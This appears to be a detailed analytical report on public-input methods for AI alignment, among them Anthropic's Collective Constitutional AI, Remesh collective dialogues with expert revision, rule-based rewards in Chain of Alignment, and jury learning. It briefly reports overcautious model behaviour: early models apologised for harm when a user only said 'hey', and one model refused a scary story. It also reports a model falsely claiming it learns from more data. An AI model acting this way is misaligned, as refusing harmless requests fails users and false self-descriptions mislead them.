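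| 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 | Out |
| 20% | 95% | 42.5% | 0.19 | Out |
| 88% | 84% | 86.8% | 0.74 | In |
| 100% | 72% | 91.6% | 0.72 | Out |

The statement in the first row would easily win a majority vote, but the smaller group's opposition keeps it out. The second row has the same score because GAC ignores group size. If agreement is about equal in the two groups, a vote in the smaller group moves the score roughly 2.3 times as much as a vote in the larger one, whereas a simple vote count weights all participants equally. The rule is strict enough that the statement in the last row fails even though more people support it than the one above it. At this cut-off, no statement can qualify if more than 27.7% of either group votes "disagree" or "pass", and in the smaller group those people would be only about 8% of all participants.

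*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 legal analysis, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is wrong if it means that a majority is enough for a statement to pass, as the first row shows, but it fits what happens after a statement passes. In the third row, 13% of participants did not agree with the statement, and the resulting principle would still shape the model they use.

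GAC protects only the groups that the clustering finds. Suppose 5% of each opinion group use wheelchairs, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes comfortably. The researchers chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of appearing to speak for particular communities, so their analysis cannot show whether anything like this happened.

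According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), the process "provides no formal guarantees" and makes no use of established results in social choice. The paper proposes treating the task as multi-winner voting, in which voters choose a set of candidates together, as they do when electing a committee. The candidates would be values, and the winning set would be the constitution. GAC judges each statement separately, so a group whose distinctive concerns never pass can end up with a constitution made entirely of principles that everybody wanted. A proportional multi-winner rule could instead give a group with 30% of the voters about 30% of the places. However, the constitution would then contain principles that most participants reject, which GAC is designed to prevent.

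### Where the line fell

The researchers set the cut-off to match the size of Anthropic's existing constitution, not to reflect a view about how much consensus is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and worked down the GAC ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public, so a longer constitution would have let in more of the public's statements. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length and density because they knew that the training procedure worked with the existing one. The last statement they accepted scored 0.723. Across all the statements, the average GAC was 0.64 and the median was 0.70, so fewer than half were accepted.

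Participants mostly agreed. Huang and colleagues measured division with a polarisation index, equal to 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed with a statement and the share who disagreed. The index is 1 when the two sides are equal and 0 when everybody takes the same side. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement would score if 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could therefore bridge partisan divides. However, people who agree on broad principles may still disagree about particular cases.

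Some of the excluded statements had little support in any opinion group, such as those proposing that AI "should be an ordained minister", "should have emotion" and "should not give advice", and that developers should not train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Two others failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One would have the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and the other would have it put individual liberty and personal responsibility ahead of the welfare of the group.

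The researchers wrote both as seed statements to represent opposite sides of a familiar political argument. Leaving both out avoids imposing either view on people who reject it. But people will still ask a chatbot about taxes, vaccination and gun control, and its constitution gives it no direct guidance on the political conflict behind those questions. The chatbot's answers will depend on its other principles and on what it learned elsewhere in training.

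The researchers had tagged eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial. None of the eight appears in the finished constitution, although a differently worded principle covers one of their topics, conspiracy theories. The missing statements include calls to prioritise marginalised communities, to protect free speech even when content is offensive, to support democracy and to respect non-Western perspectives. The high agreement on the remaining statements is partly a result of this selection.

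### From statements to principles

The accepted statements still contained many repetitions. Three people independently grouped similar ones and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they merged "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" with two other statements on discrimination and reduced ten statements about objectivity to four.

Merging duplicate principles affects training because principles are drawn at random, so an idea that appears in ten of them guides ten times as many comparisons as an idea that appears in one. The researchers worried that repetition might reflect chance, because participants could not see everything that others had submitted. In the blog post, Huang and colleagues concede that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and they say they are unsure whether they made the right choice. The merging was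 also incomplete. The final list has separate principles favoring the response that is "as truthful as possible", the one closest to the truth, the one most grounded in facts and the one that keeps most closely to facts over opinion. Factual accuracy therefore has much more influence than privacy, which has a single principle.

Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for the feedback model. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They kept the changes small, but the new format turns a rule into a comparison. One participant wrote that an AI should never give information without being confident of it. Under the corresponding principle, the feedback model chooses the response least likely to do this, even if both responses are reckless.

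The process produced 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists beside the company's own 58. Some read like ordinary people's thoughts about an unfamiliar technology, such as that the model should prefer the response that is "least scary" or has "the least jealousy towards humans". The public list puts more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tends to describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's more often describes behaviour to avoid.

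The researchers tagged each principle with a short summary and found that roughly half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes the same result as 50% divergence. Both descriptions are fair, but the number depends heavily on how broadly one defines a concept. For instance, the researchers were unsure whether a public principle about sexual harassment matched a company principle about harassment in general.

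Four of Anthropic's principles concern offence or harm to people from non-Western, less industrialised or less wealthy backgrounds. The public constitution covers acceptance of people of different races, religions and economic backgrounds, but has nothing specifically about non-Western audiences. The Americans polled had no particular reason to propose it. In this respect, Anthropic's list, written without a vote, covered people outside the polled population better.

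### Two models that differ only in their constitutions

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution, a "public" model and a "standard" one. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model of the time, and they shared initial training data, helpfulness data, settings, random seeds and prompts. Any difference between them should therefore come from the constitutions. This is a stronger design than a comparison with a commercial model, which would differ in many other ways. The researchers included Claude Instant 1.2 mainly to check that their training had worked.

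| Measure | Standard model | Public model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge and language) | 72.4% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.2% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 0.0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 0.0 |

The first two rows show that the public constitution did not measurably reduce the model's abilities. The other two give Elo scores, calculated from conversations in which raters talked with two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. The models were about equally helpful.

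The publications differ on harmlessness. The blog post reports no significant difference among the models, and the policy memo calls the public and standard models equally harmless, but the paper describes the standard model's 22-point lead as "only just statistically significant". It is unclear what this score measures, because the paper's table labels the row "harmfulness" and the text then says that people found the standard model slightly more helpful. If the score measures harmlessness, as most of the discussion implies, the standard model, trained on the company's constitution, did slightly better. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the disputed difference is very small.

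The clearest result in favour of the public constitution came from BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ asks questions about situations described with too little information to answer them, then checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public model was less biased than the standard model on all nine social dimensions, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance, and less biased than Claude Instant 1.2 on six of the nine. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's concern for accessibility may explain the improvement on disability. Alternatively, the public's many principles about objectivity may have taught the model not to guess, which would lower its bias score on every dimension. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. In the blog post, the researchers call the overall difference clear but small.

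OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. On this test, the public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, even though a cross-section of Americans had written its constitution. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, whereas people who answer surveys usually give one. If so, the model scored lower for doing what participants had asked. OpinionQA measures whether a model shares people's opinions, so it misses that people with opinions of their own may still want a chatbot to be impartial. The constitution made no measurable difference to which political groups the model resembled most, and both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives.

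The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model said it had no view. When asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model began one and the public model refused, in keeping with the principle about being least scary. These examples suggest that individual principles can affect behaviour, but prompts chosen to bring out differences are weak evidence of how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

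### What the experiment left untested

The largest gap is that Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether the public model followed the public constitution. Some of their examples are also ambiguous. In one, they asked the public model whether it agreed with the principle about not giving information without high confidence. Its answer was yes, followed by an objection that withholding information because of low confidence could limit transparency. The researchers counted this as agreement.

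Some principles may also have had little effect on training because of the prompts used. The researchers used the same prompts, meant to draw out harmful responses, for both models, and in the blog post they call this "likely a mistake". Two replies to a request for help with a crime may differ a good deal in harmfulness but hardly at all in accessibility to people with disabilities, so the feedback model can learn little about accessibility from comparing them.

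The constitution does not weight its principles, so one that people cared about deeply has no more force than one they mildly approved of. It also has no rules for resolving conflicts between principles. In one published example, the models were asked whether they could learn new things. The standard model correctly explained that it did not learn from experience, while the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data. Huang and colleagues link this answer to a principle, found only in the public constitution, that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". Here that principle conflicted with the same constitution's repeated calls for truthfulness.

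Participants had little opportunity to resolve such conflicts because they voted on statements one at a time, without discussing them. They also saw no examples of how a model might behave under each rule. Huang and colleagues recommend that future versions include deliberation, examples and judgements on particular cases, along with much more human input on how to weigh principles against each other.

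Early versions of both models apologised for harmful behaviour when a user had only said "hey", because the training had rewarded harmlessness too heavily. The researchers reduced the weight of the harmlessness data until the models behaved sensibly. They doubted that they could have trained the models at all without close help from the inventors of Constitutional AI. Outside groups that hope to use the method independently may find it harder to get this expertise than to collect votes.

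### Later versions

Later researchers have mostly changed the method instead of repeating the experiment. To study adherence, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assembled 185 principles in *C3AI*, including versions of the 20 statements that participants in the 2023 exercise agreed with most and the 20 they disagreed with most. They had a language model choose between pairs of responses using one principle at a time, and compared its choices with people's. The model's choices matched people's better when it used positively worded principles, such as preferring the most reliable response, than when it used negative ones, such as preferring the least unreliable.

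When Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned models on constitutions, the pattern reversed: the models followed negatively worded principles well and positive ones poorly. Models may therefore have trouble following the public constitution, since more than half of it is positive. This evidence is indirect, because the models were trained for a safety study that did not test the public constitution as a whole. The study also found that 15 principles selected from an existing list of 58 were enough to maintain performance on safety tests. If that result holds more widely, the 2023 researchers had less reason to match the length of Anthropic's constitution and could have set their cut-off by the level of consensus they wanted.

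Another weakness is that general principles leave out much of what people care about in actual conversations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) draws principles from both people's broad statements about how AI should behave and the reasons annotators write down for preferring one response to another. In one example, a user sends a nonsense sentence and the annotator prefers the longer of two polite requests for clarification. The annotator wrote that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive, whereas an observer might have concluded from the choice alone that the annotator valued detail.

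Bell and colleagues note that Collective Constitutional AI covers only general principles, but their findings also support asking for them. Concerns about fairness and safety appeared much more often in people's broad statements than in their reasons for preferring particular responses, because annotators seldom have reason to mention them when a model already behaves well. Survey participants preferred the new constitution to one inferred from choices without reasons. The two constitutions made little difference to benchmark scores, and the study did not compare either with the 2023 public constitution.

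The Collective Intelligence Project has since made the process available to smaller communities. The project's *Community Models* describes how members propose and vote on principles through Polis, and how GAC selects the ones that every opinion group supports. Each time a user asks a question, the model checks the question against the resulting constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft and revises it. This requires no further training, which removes the technical obstacle the 2023 team met, and any open-source model can use the constitution. The project's *Community Model Library* lists a chatbot based on the original American exercise alongside more than twenty others.

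Three of the communities proposed principles specific to their own circumstances. Sri Lankan journalists asked for explanations of technology policy with local examples, and Nigerian social media influencers wanted warnings about ethical and cultural red lines. A group of people returning from long prison sentences wanted the model to always recommend legal counsel before contact with a parole officer, because therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear. A national sample would probably not produce that last principle, and a panel of outside experts might also miss it.

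All three groups finished their constitutions, but their members then made little use of the chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that someone using a personal assistant can simply tell it what they want. It now recommends the process for systems that individuals cannot adjust, such as a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's triage system. It also found that people tend to offer abstract values before concrete needs, and advises future groups to start with specific cases where existing models fail them.

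In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose recording the disagreements that GAC discards in the constitution itself. Their plan is for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision would deliberately leave the matter open until the model is in use. A contested provision would keep a main wording and one or more minority wordings of equal standing. To be recorded this way, a disagreement would have to persist after informed discussion, belong to an identifiable group and concern values instead of facts. The clash between the common good and individual liberty might well meet those conditions, but the 2023 votes cannot establish this because the participants never discussed the question.

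Beltoft and colleagues have so far tested the process only in a computer simulation. The constitution remained stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people of good intent held 75% of the seats on the deliberative body, so the selection of its members is critical. The proposal also leaves open how a model should handle a contested provision. The model could present several positions, follow the main wording by default or hand the decision to a person. Anthropic still writes the constitution for its deployed models, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the current document as the company's own vision of Claude's values.

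## Democratic policy development: guidelines from public dialogue and expert revision

Democratic policy development uses public discussion and expert revision to produce a short set of guidelines for how an AI assistant should handle one kind of request, such as a request for medical advice. Konya and colleagues developed the process in three months in 2023 as part of OpenAI's programme *Democratic Inputs to AI*. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the Americans who wrote the principles voted on one another's statements without discussing them, and outside experts had no chance to correct the result.

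### The case for informed consensus

Konya and colleagues want policies to reflect "informed public will", but they see two obstacles. People hold conflicting views, so someone has to decide which views a policy should include. Most people also lack some of the knowledge that a good policy requires.

Their answer to the first problem comes from peace negotiations, in which mediators look for points that every party can accept. A final agreement usually also includes trade-offs, but the common ground makes the harder issues more manageable. Finding it requires a shared understanding of the facts, which the public often lacks on contentious subjects. Citizens' assemblies create that understanding by teaching their members about an issue and having them deliberate. But an assembly can take months to organise and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Konya and colleagues argue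 that an online dialogue can provide similar benefits in days and for thousands of dollars.

To bring in expertise, they treat a policy as having two properties that different people can improve. Representativeness is how well it reflects informed public consensus, and quality is how clear it is and how well it reflects expert knowledge. The process therefore alternates between the public and the experts, in five steps:

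1. **Learn public views.** A group of 250 to 300 people learns about the issue, discusses it and proposes what the AI should do.
2. **Draft a policy.** Software finds the answers with the broadest support, GPT-4 turns them into clauses, and the organisers choose among the clauses.
3. **Revise with experts.** Specialists point out gaps, ambiguities and errors.
4. **Revise with the public.** Another 250 to 300 people comment on the draft and give reasons for and against it.
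5. **Hold a final vote.** About 1,000 people vote on each clause and on the whole policy.

An expert can make a policy more accurate but less popular, so the last two steps are also a check on the third.

### Collective dialogues and predicted votes

The public steps take place on Remesh, an online platform run by the company where Konya works. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), the United Nations has run more than 60 peacebuilding dialogues on Remesh since 2020, including during ceasefire negotiations in Libya.

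In a collective dialogue, a moderator sends participants information, polls and open questions. After answering an open question, participants vote on whether they agree with some of the other participants' answers and choose between others shown in pairs. In a live session, they then learn what share of the group agreed with their own answer and see a selection of representative responses. The moderator can follow up on anything unexpected. Participants can also complete a dialogue in their own time, but then they evaluate only earlier participants' answers and don't see the group's results.

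If 250 people each answer a question, there are 62,500 pairs of a person and an answer, far too many to vote on. Remesh therefore collects a few votes from each person and predicts the rest, a technique called elicitation inference. Its main model in 2023 combined a language model with a latent factor model. The latent factor model uses the votes so far to place every participant and answer along a few dimensions. If somebody has voted like people who favour cautious medical advice, the model predicts that they will agree with another cautious answer. The language model helps the system apply what it has learned to new answers and other languages.

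In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) measure the efficiency of this approach as $NK/n$, where $N$ is the number of people, $K$ the number of answers and $n$ the number of votes collected. With 250 people, 250 answers and 20 votes per person, the efficiency is 12.5. If the people and answers both double but each person still casts 20 votes, the efficiency rises to 25. They report that the number of votes needed per person can stay constant as a dialogue grows, which makes large dialogues practical.

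Predicting votes instead of collecting them can miss the views of small groups. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), a later study that used the same technique, had around 300 participants but collected only about ten votes on each statement, so the software had to predict roughly 97% of the votes. Black participants made up 12% of the sample, so a typical statement received about one actual vote from them, and the estimate of their views on it was almost entirely a prediction. The software could easily miss a group's objection if nothing in the group's earlier votes suggested it.

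### From answers to a draft policy

To find points of consensus, Konya and colleagues rank answers by max-min bridging agreement:

$$b_i=\min(a_{i1},a_{i2},\ldots,a_{iN})$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the estimated share of group $j$ that agrees with answer $i$, and $N$ is the number of groups. If 80% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 60% of Republicans agree with an answer, its score is 0.60. Raising agreement among Democrats to 95% would not change this score but would raise GAC, which multiplies the groups' rates together. This scoring resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, but applies to groups instead of individuals.

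Another difference is that Polis had found opinion groups in the votes themselves, whereas Konya and colleagues grouped participants by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. This approach can miss a disagreement that cuts across all of these groups. In one dialogue, 273 people considered how an AI should answer questions about vaccines when medical opinion is divided. One participant wanted the AI to set out the arguments on each side, and another wanted it to avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. Each proposal had an estimated 55% agreement overall and at least 51% in every group shown for age, religion and gender. The two proposals are incompatible, but by this measure they bridged those groups equally well.

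GPT-4 summarises the answers with the highest scores and writes policy clauses based on them. Its instructions include two example clauses written by the researchers, one of which calls for accurate and well-sourced information. These examples could have influenced the content of the drafts as well as their style.

The software then checks each clause against the public's answers. It finds the answer that best supports the clause and uses GPT-4 to estimate how strongly the answer entails it, from 0 (not at all) to 1. The justification score multiplies that estimate by the answer's bridging agreement:

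$$\text{justification}=\text{entailment}\times\text{bridging agreement}$$

Under the paper's example clause, the AI should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The supporting answer has a bridging agreement of 0.6 and an entailment of 0.8, so the clause scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The answer is narrower than the clause, since it applies only when a user clearly intends to use vaccine information for a health decision, and it doesn't mention links. An agreement of 0.6 means about 40% of the least favourable group did not agree with the answer, which is a loose standard for consensus.

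A run typically produces 30 to 40 clauses. The organisers read them in order of justification, alongside the answers that support them, and select 7 to 15 for the first draft.

### Revision by doctors and the public

The medical policy shows what experts can contribute. An early draft told the AI to offer options based on research from "trusted sources", without defining the term. Doctors who reviewed it suggested a ranking of medical evidence, and the organisers added a clause that lists the sources from most to least trustworthy:

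1. guidelines from medical societies
2. meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies
3. single randomised controlled trials
4. observational studies
5. doctors' opinions

Few members of the public could have written this list, and it gives a model much more guidance than the original phrase did. But in the final vote, 64% supported the clause, the second-lowest figure among the 11 clauses. A similar ranking in the vaccine policy received 73%. The doctors' advice probably made the policy better but somewhat less representative, although most voters still accepted it.

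In the second public dialogue, participants said what worried them about each section of the draft and how they would improve it. The organisers revised the text to address these concerns, particularly those of people who did not support it. They also compiled a "citizens' statement" of the most widely shared reasons for and against the policy, which voters saw before the final vote. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that such a statement may not meet the deliberative standards of one written by a citizens' assembly.

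### Three trials with the American public

Konya and colleagues ran the whole process three times in the United States, recruiting participants through Prolific, a website that supplies volunteers for research. Each run took about two weeks and produced around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes.

| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
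| Cost of recruiting participants | $12,000 | $9,651 | $9,544 |
| Support for the whole policy | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Lowest support in any demographic group | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Support for individual clauses | 63–81% | 76–94% | 64–95% |

The costs cover only recruitment, so comparing them with the full price of a citizens' assembly makes the online process look cheaper than it is. The support figures are more reliable than the estimates behind the first draft because participants voted on the policies directly. Each demographic group had at least 100 members, but a result from 100 people has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

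The researchers chose vaccines to test whether the process could handle a politically divisive subject. The final policy had the support of 87% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 72% of Republicans. That is a considerable achievement, although agreement was greatest on the least contentious points. The clause on recommending a medical professional had 94% support, while the least popular clause, on the harder problem of what to say when medical evidence conflicts, had 64%.

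The figures probably overstate support among Americans as a whole, because the participants were unusually optimistic about AI. Only 26% of voters on the medical policy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a Pew survey from 2023. Among these concerned voters, 54% supported the policy, 27% opposed it and 19% were unsure. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support for the policy could be as much as ten points lower. Adjusting the sample to match the Pew figures reduces support from 75% to about 66%.

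The same data show a weakness in the 70% minimum. The researchers calculated it without grouping people by their attitudes to AI, so it took no account of a group that contained about half the country. If they had included these attitudes, the minimum for the medical policy would have been 54%.

Konya and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the policies with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It found no conflicts, but it classed between 73% and 87% of the comparisons as unrelated, so the test was not very demanding.

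More importantly, nobody voted on an alternative policy. Doctors working alone, or GPT-4 with no public input, might also have written guidelines that 75% of Americans would support. Polling the same people on such a draft would have shown how much the public dialogues added.

### Evidence of deliberation

In deliberative theory, a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). It therefore matters whether participants reconsidered their views or only reported the ones they arrived with.

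Konya and colleagues tested whether taking part changed participants' views. Before and after each of the first two dialogues, they asked whether the public has insights that could help guide how AI assistants answer difficult questions. In the final dialogue, before and after participants voted on the policy's clauses, they asked whether participants supported the policy. The share who answered yes rose every time, which Konya and colleagues call "basic evidence of deliberative state change".

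This evidence is very basic. The first question measures confidence in the public, not views on medicine or war, and people who have just spent time giving their opinions may well decide that opinions like theirs are useful. They may also guess what the organisers hope to hear. Support for the policy rose after people had read and voted on its clauses, which they could do without considering anyone else's reasons, so familiarity with the text could be enough to explain the rise.

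Control groups would help separate these explanations. The researchers could have randomly assigned some participants to read the same background material without seeing other people's answers, and others to answer the question twice with an unrelated task in between. If support had risen equally in all groups, the exchange of views could not have been the reason.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) shows why measuring the effect of discussion requires comparing processes. In the experiment, 746 people helped to allocate an AI safety budget in three ways. They discussed it with AI agents, let an agent discuss it for them, or gave their views to a single AI system that drew up the budget alone. Participants' views changed significantly under every process, including the one with no group discussion, so a before-and-after change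 alone is not evidence about discussion. Views changed more when people joined the discussion themselves than when an agent represented them, and that difference is better evidence of what discussion does.

Across the dialogues in the 2023 trials, 87% of participants called the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 79% believed the organisers would use their contributions appropriately, and 75% said they would trust the process to produce a policy reflecting informed consensus. These answers are a good sign for any organisation that needs people to take part, although people can enjoy a discussion without changing their minds.

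### Limits and proposed remedies

Konya and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and list eight limitations, with a possible remedy for each.

| Limitation | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Participants must be able to learn the issue quickly, and all receive the same material | A longer process, questions to experts, or chatbots that tailor the teaching |
| Participants need internet access and some technical skill | Local support, messaging apps, phone calls and better sampling worldwide |
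| The process may struggle to write long, technical policies | Separate processes for parts of a subject, followed by a step to reconcile them |
| The wording may be too loose to implement | Extra dialogues on definitions, edge cases and loopholes |
| Organisers make many influential decisions | Standard procedures, outside governance and transparency |
| The process looks for consensus even where none exists | A different measure of representation, such as a simple approval vote |
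| Participants never meet | Other forms of interaction, although text reduces some biases |
| Nobody measures the policy's quality objectively | Tests of consistency, or of whether different readers interpret the policy alike |

The sixth limitation goes to the heart of the method. Some questions need an answer even when no answer is popular in every group. Konya and colleagues offer a more flexible formula for these cases:

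$$R_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i-a_{ij})}\,s_j^{\beta}\,a_{ij}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i-a_{ij})}\,s_j^{\beta}}$$

$R_i$ is a weighted average of the groups' agreement with answer $i$, and $s_j$ is group $j$'s share of the population. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the groups that agree least, and $\beta$ controls how much a group's size counts. Suppose a proposal has 90% agreement in a group with 70% of the population and 40% agreement in a group with the other 30%. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, the formula gives ordinary overall agreement, 75%. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0$, it gives about 44%, and as $\alpha$ grows the result approaches the max-min score of 40%.

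The formula makes explicit how far to favour overall agreement over the bridging score, but someone still has to decide this. Favouring overall agreement allows a decision on a divisive question by restoring the majority's advantage, which the bridging score was meant to remove. Konya and colleagues consider the right measure an open question and say it may depend on the situation.

### Chain of Alignment

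Nobody trained a model on the three policies, so the trials could not show whether public guidelines change how a model behaves. The 2024 study *Chain of Alignment* begins to address this gap by converting public goals into a numerical score for a model's responses.

Konya and colleagues propose asking the public only what a chatbot should achieve, and asking experts which behaviour would achieve it. When people judge behaviour directly, their answers combine values with predictions. For example, someone evaluating replies to a user in a medical emergency may want the reply most likely to keep the user alive, but choose badly because they know little about medicine. Two people who both want the user to survive may also appear to disagree because they make different predictions about which reply will help.

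Konya and colleagues tried this on three kinds of mental health query: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. For each, around 300 members of the public proposed good outcomes, bad outcomes and values the chatbot should respect. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with estimated support above about 50% in every group, and seven mental health experts revised the drafts. Around 300 people then voted. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group, thresholds the researchers admit are "somewhat arbitrary".

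Support for each set of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, with a margin of error of two points. Support in the least supportive group for each set ranged from 92% to 96%, and this time the groups included people with different attitudes to AI. Konya and colleagues contrast this with 76% support for an earlier policy on mental health, but the 76% in the 2023 results is for a single clause on how to respond to a user in crisis.

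They suspect that support rose because they had separated values from predictions. That may be part of the reason, but the objectives are also easier to accept. One is that "the user avoids impulsive actions", which few people seem likely to vote against. The difficult choices come later, when somebody must decide what a chatbot should do to achieve that.

The experts made those choices by writing between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of query. For the objective on impulsive actions, one rule is to avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling a user to end a relationship. Another rule forbids promising that a recommendation will improve symptoms, because users might otherwise form a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health. Several experts then judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective. Those judgements give the rule a weight, $w_r$, and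 the weights produce a score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$w_r=\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}(i_{rj}-d_{rj}),\qquad \mathrm{RBR}(x,y)=\frac{\sum_r w_r\,g_r(x,y)}{\sum_r w_r}$$

$J$ is the set of objectives, $i_{rj}$ is the share of experts who think that rule $r$ would help objective $j$, and $d_{rj}$ is the share who think it would hurt. A language model, GPT-4o, gives the response a grade $g_r(x,y)$ for each applicable rule, from −1 if it breaks the rule to 1 if it follows it. The rule-based reward is the weighted average of these grades. For example, if a response fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 (grade 1) and partly breaks one with a weight of 0.2 (grade −0.5), its reward is about 0.63.

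To test the scores, mental health experts rated how well 65 responses served the objectives. The correlation between their ratings and the rule-based scores was 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores also separated good responses from bad ones with an AUC of 0.964, which means that a response the experts rated positively would score higher than one they rated negatively about 96% of the time.

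These results are strong, but the sample is small, and with 65 responses the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.75 and 0.90. The experts' weighting of the rules made almost no difference, since giving every rule the same weight produced a correlation of 0.833.

The roles of the public and the experts are less clearly separated than they appear. The public ranked the objectives by importance, but the formula gives all of them equal weight. If a rule would reassure users but leave them slightly less well informed, for example, its weight depends on the experts' judgements and not on the public's ranking. Konya and colleagues also note that the process is meant to find shared goals and that future work should accommodate conflicting ones.

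Konya and colleagues fairly object that a constitutional principle such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" leaves the model to decide what counts as good, which gives it some of the public's power. A rule against promising that a treatment will work leaves much less room for interpretation. They suggest using the scores for training, for blocking poor responses while a chatbot is in use, or for safety checks before release, but the study did not test any of these uses.

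### Peacebuilding and Global Dialogues

The most demanding published use of the method since then was in peacebuilding rather than AI policy. Konya and colleagues (2025) used it with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group, and five messages to residents of the region, each with at least 84%. The top-ranked demand was a ceasefire together with the release of all hostages.

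The project showed that the more groups the organisers define, the more likely the max-min score is to reject a good statement because of a wrong prediction about one group. The organisers therefore added a second test, based on the Community Notes system that the social network X uses to choose which fact-checking notes to display. The test estimates each statement's general appeal separately from its appeal to one side, so a statement could qualify without a high predicted score in every small group. All participants then voted on the final statements, so this stage used no predicted votes.

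A small meeting of organisers and stakeholders also produced a clearer case of deliberation than the 2023 surveys did. Israeli participants had said that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 would cross a red line. Others at the meeting worried that this red line would rule out discussing why the attack had happened. They agreed to distinguish justifying an attack, which means claiming it was morally right, from explaining its causes. They reached that distinction by talking to one another, which the text-only dialogues do not allow.

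Konya and colleagues warn that the participants were self-selected peacebuilders and do not represent the wider populations. They also found that inoffensive statements tend to get higher bridging scores, since people agree more readily on abstractions than on specific proposals. The joint messages fit this pattern. A message recognising both peoples' right to self-determination had at least 96% agreement in every group, while the lowest agreement in any group was 84%, for a message demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion.

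The main continuing use of collective dialogues in AI policy is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, run with Remesh and Prolific. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes discussing questions about AI, some of which recur so that researchers can follow changes over time. According to Agnew, the project's research director, the dialogues take place every two months with people from more than 70 countries, and the project uses the results as a standard for evaluating models. The dialogues extend the method well beyond the United States, but they serve mainly to collect opinions and evaluate models. They lack the expert revision and final vote that turned the 2023 discussions into policies.

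## Jury learning: deciding explicitly whose labels count

Jury learning builds a classifier that follows the judgement of people the developer has openly chosen. The developer sets a jury composition, for example six women and six men, and the system predicts how annotators with those traits would label each new item. Collective Constitutional AI and democratic policy development are used to find wording that different groups can accept. But an online forum's operator often can't compromise in that way, because a comment either stays up or comes down.

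### A classifier always sides with someone

If one annotator labels a photograph as a cat and another labels it as a dog, one of them has probably made a mistake. Mitchell Gordon, who led the work on jury learning, uses this example in Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) and contrasts it with toxic comments, where people often disagree about what the right answer should be. Clearer instructions might remove some of that disagreement, but Gordon and colleagues argue that much of it is irreducible because people draw the line between rudeness and harassment in different places. Any single answer from a classifier will therefore match some annotators' labels and not others'.

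The usual measures of accuracy hide how often this happens. They compare a classifier's answers with the majority label, so a classifier that always agrees with the majority gets a perfect score. Gordon and colleagues report that a classifier's AUC on one toxicity task fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the calculation included the labels of people outside the majority. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.) *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement* (Gordon, 2023) concludes that standard measures dramatically overstate performance on many such tasks.

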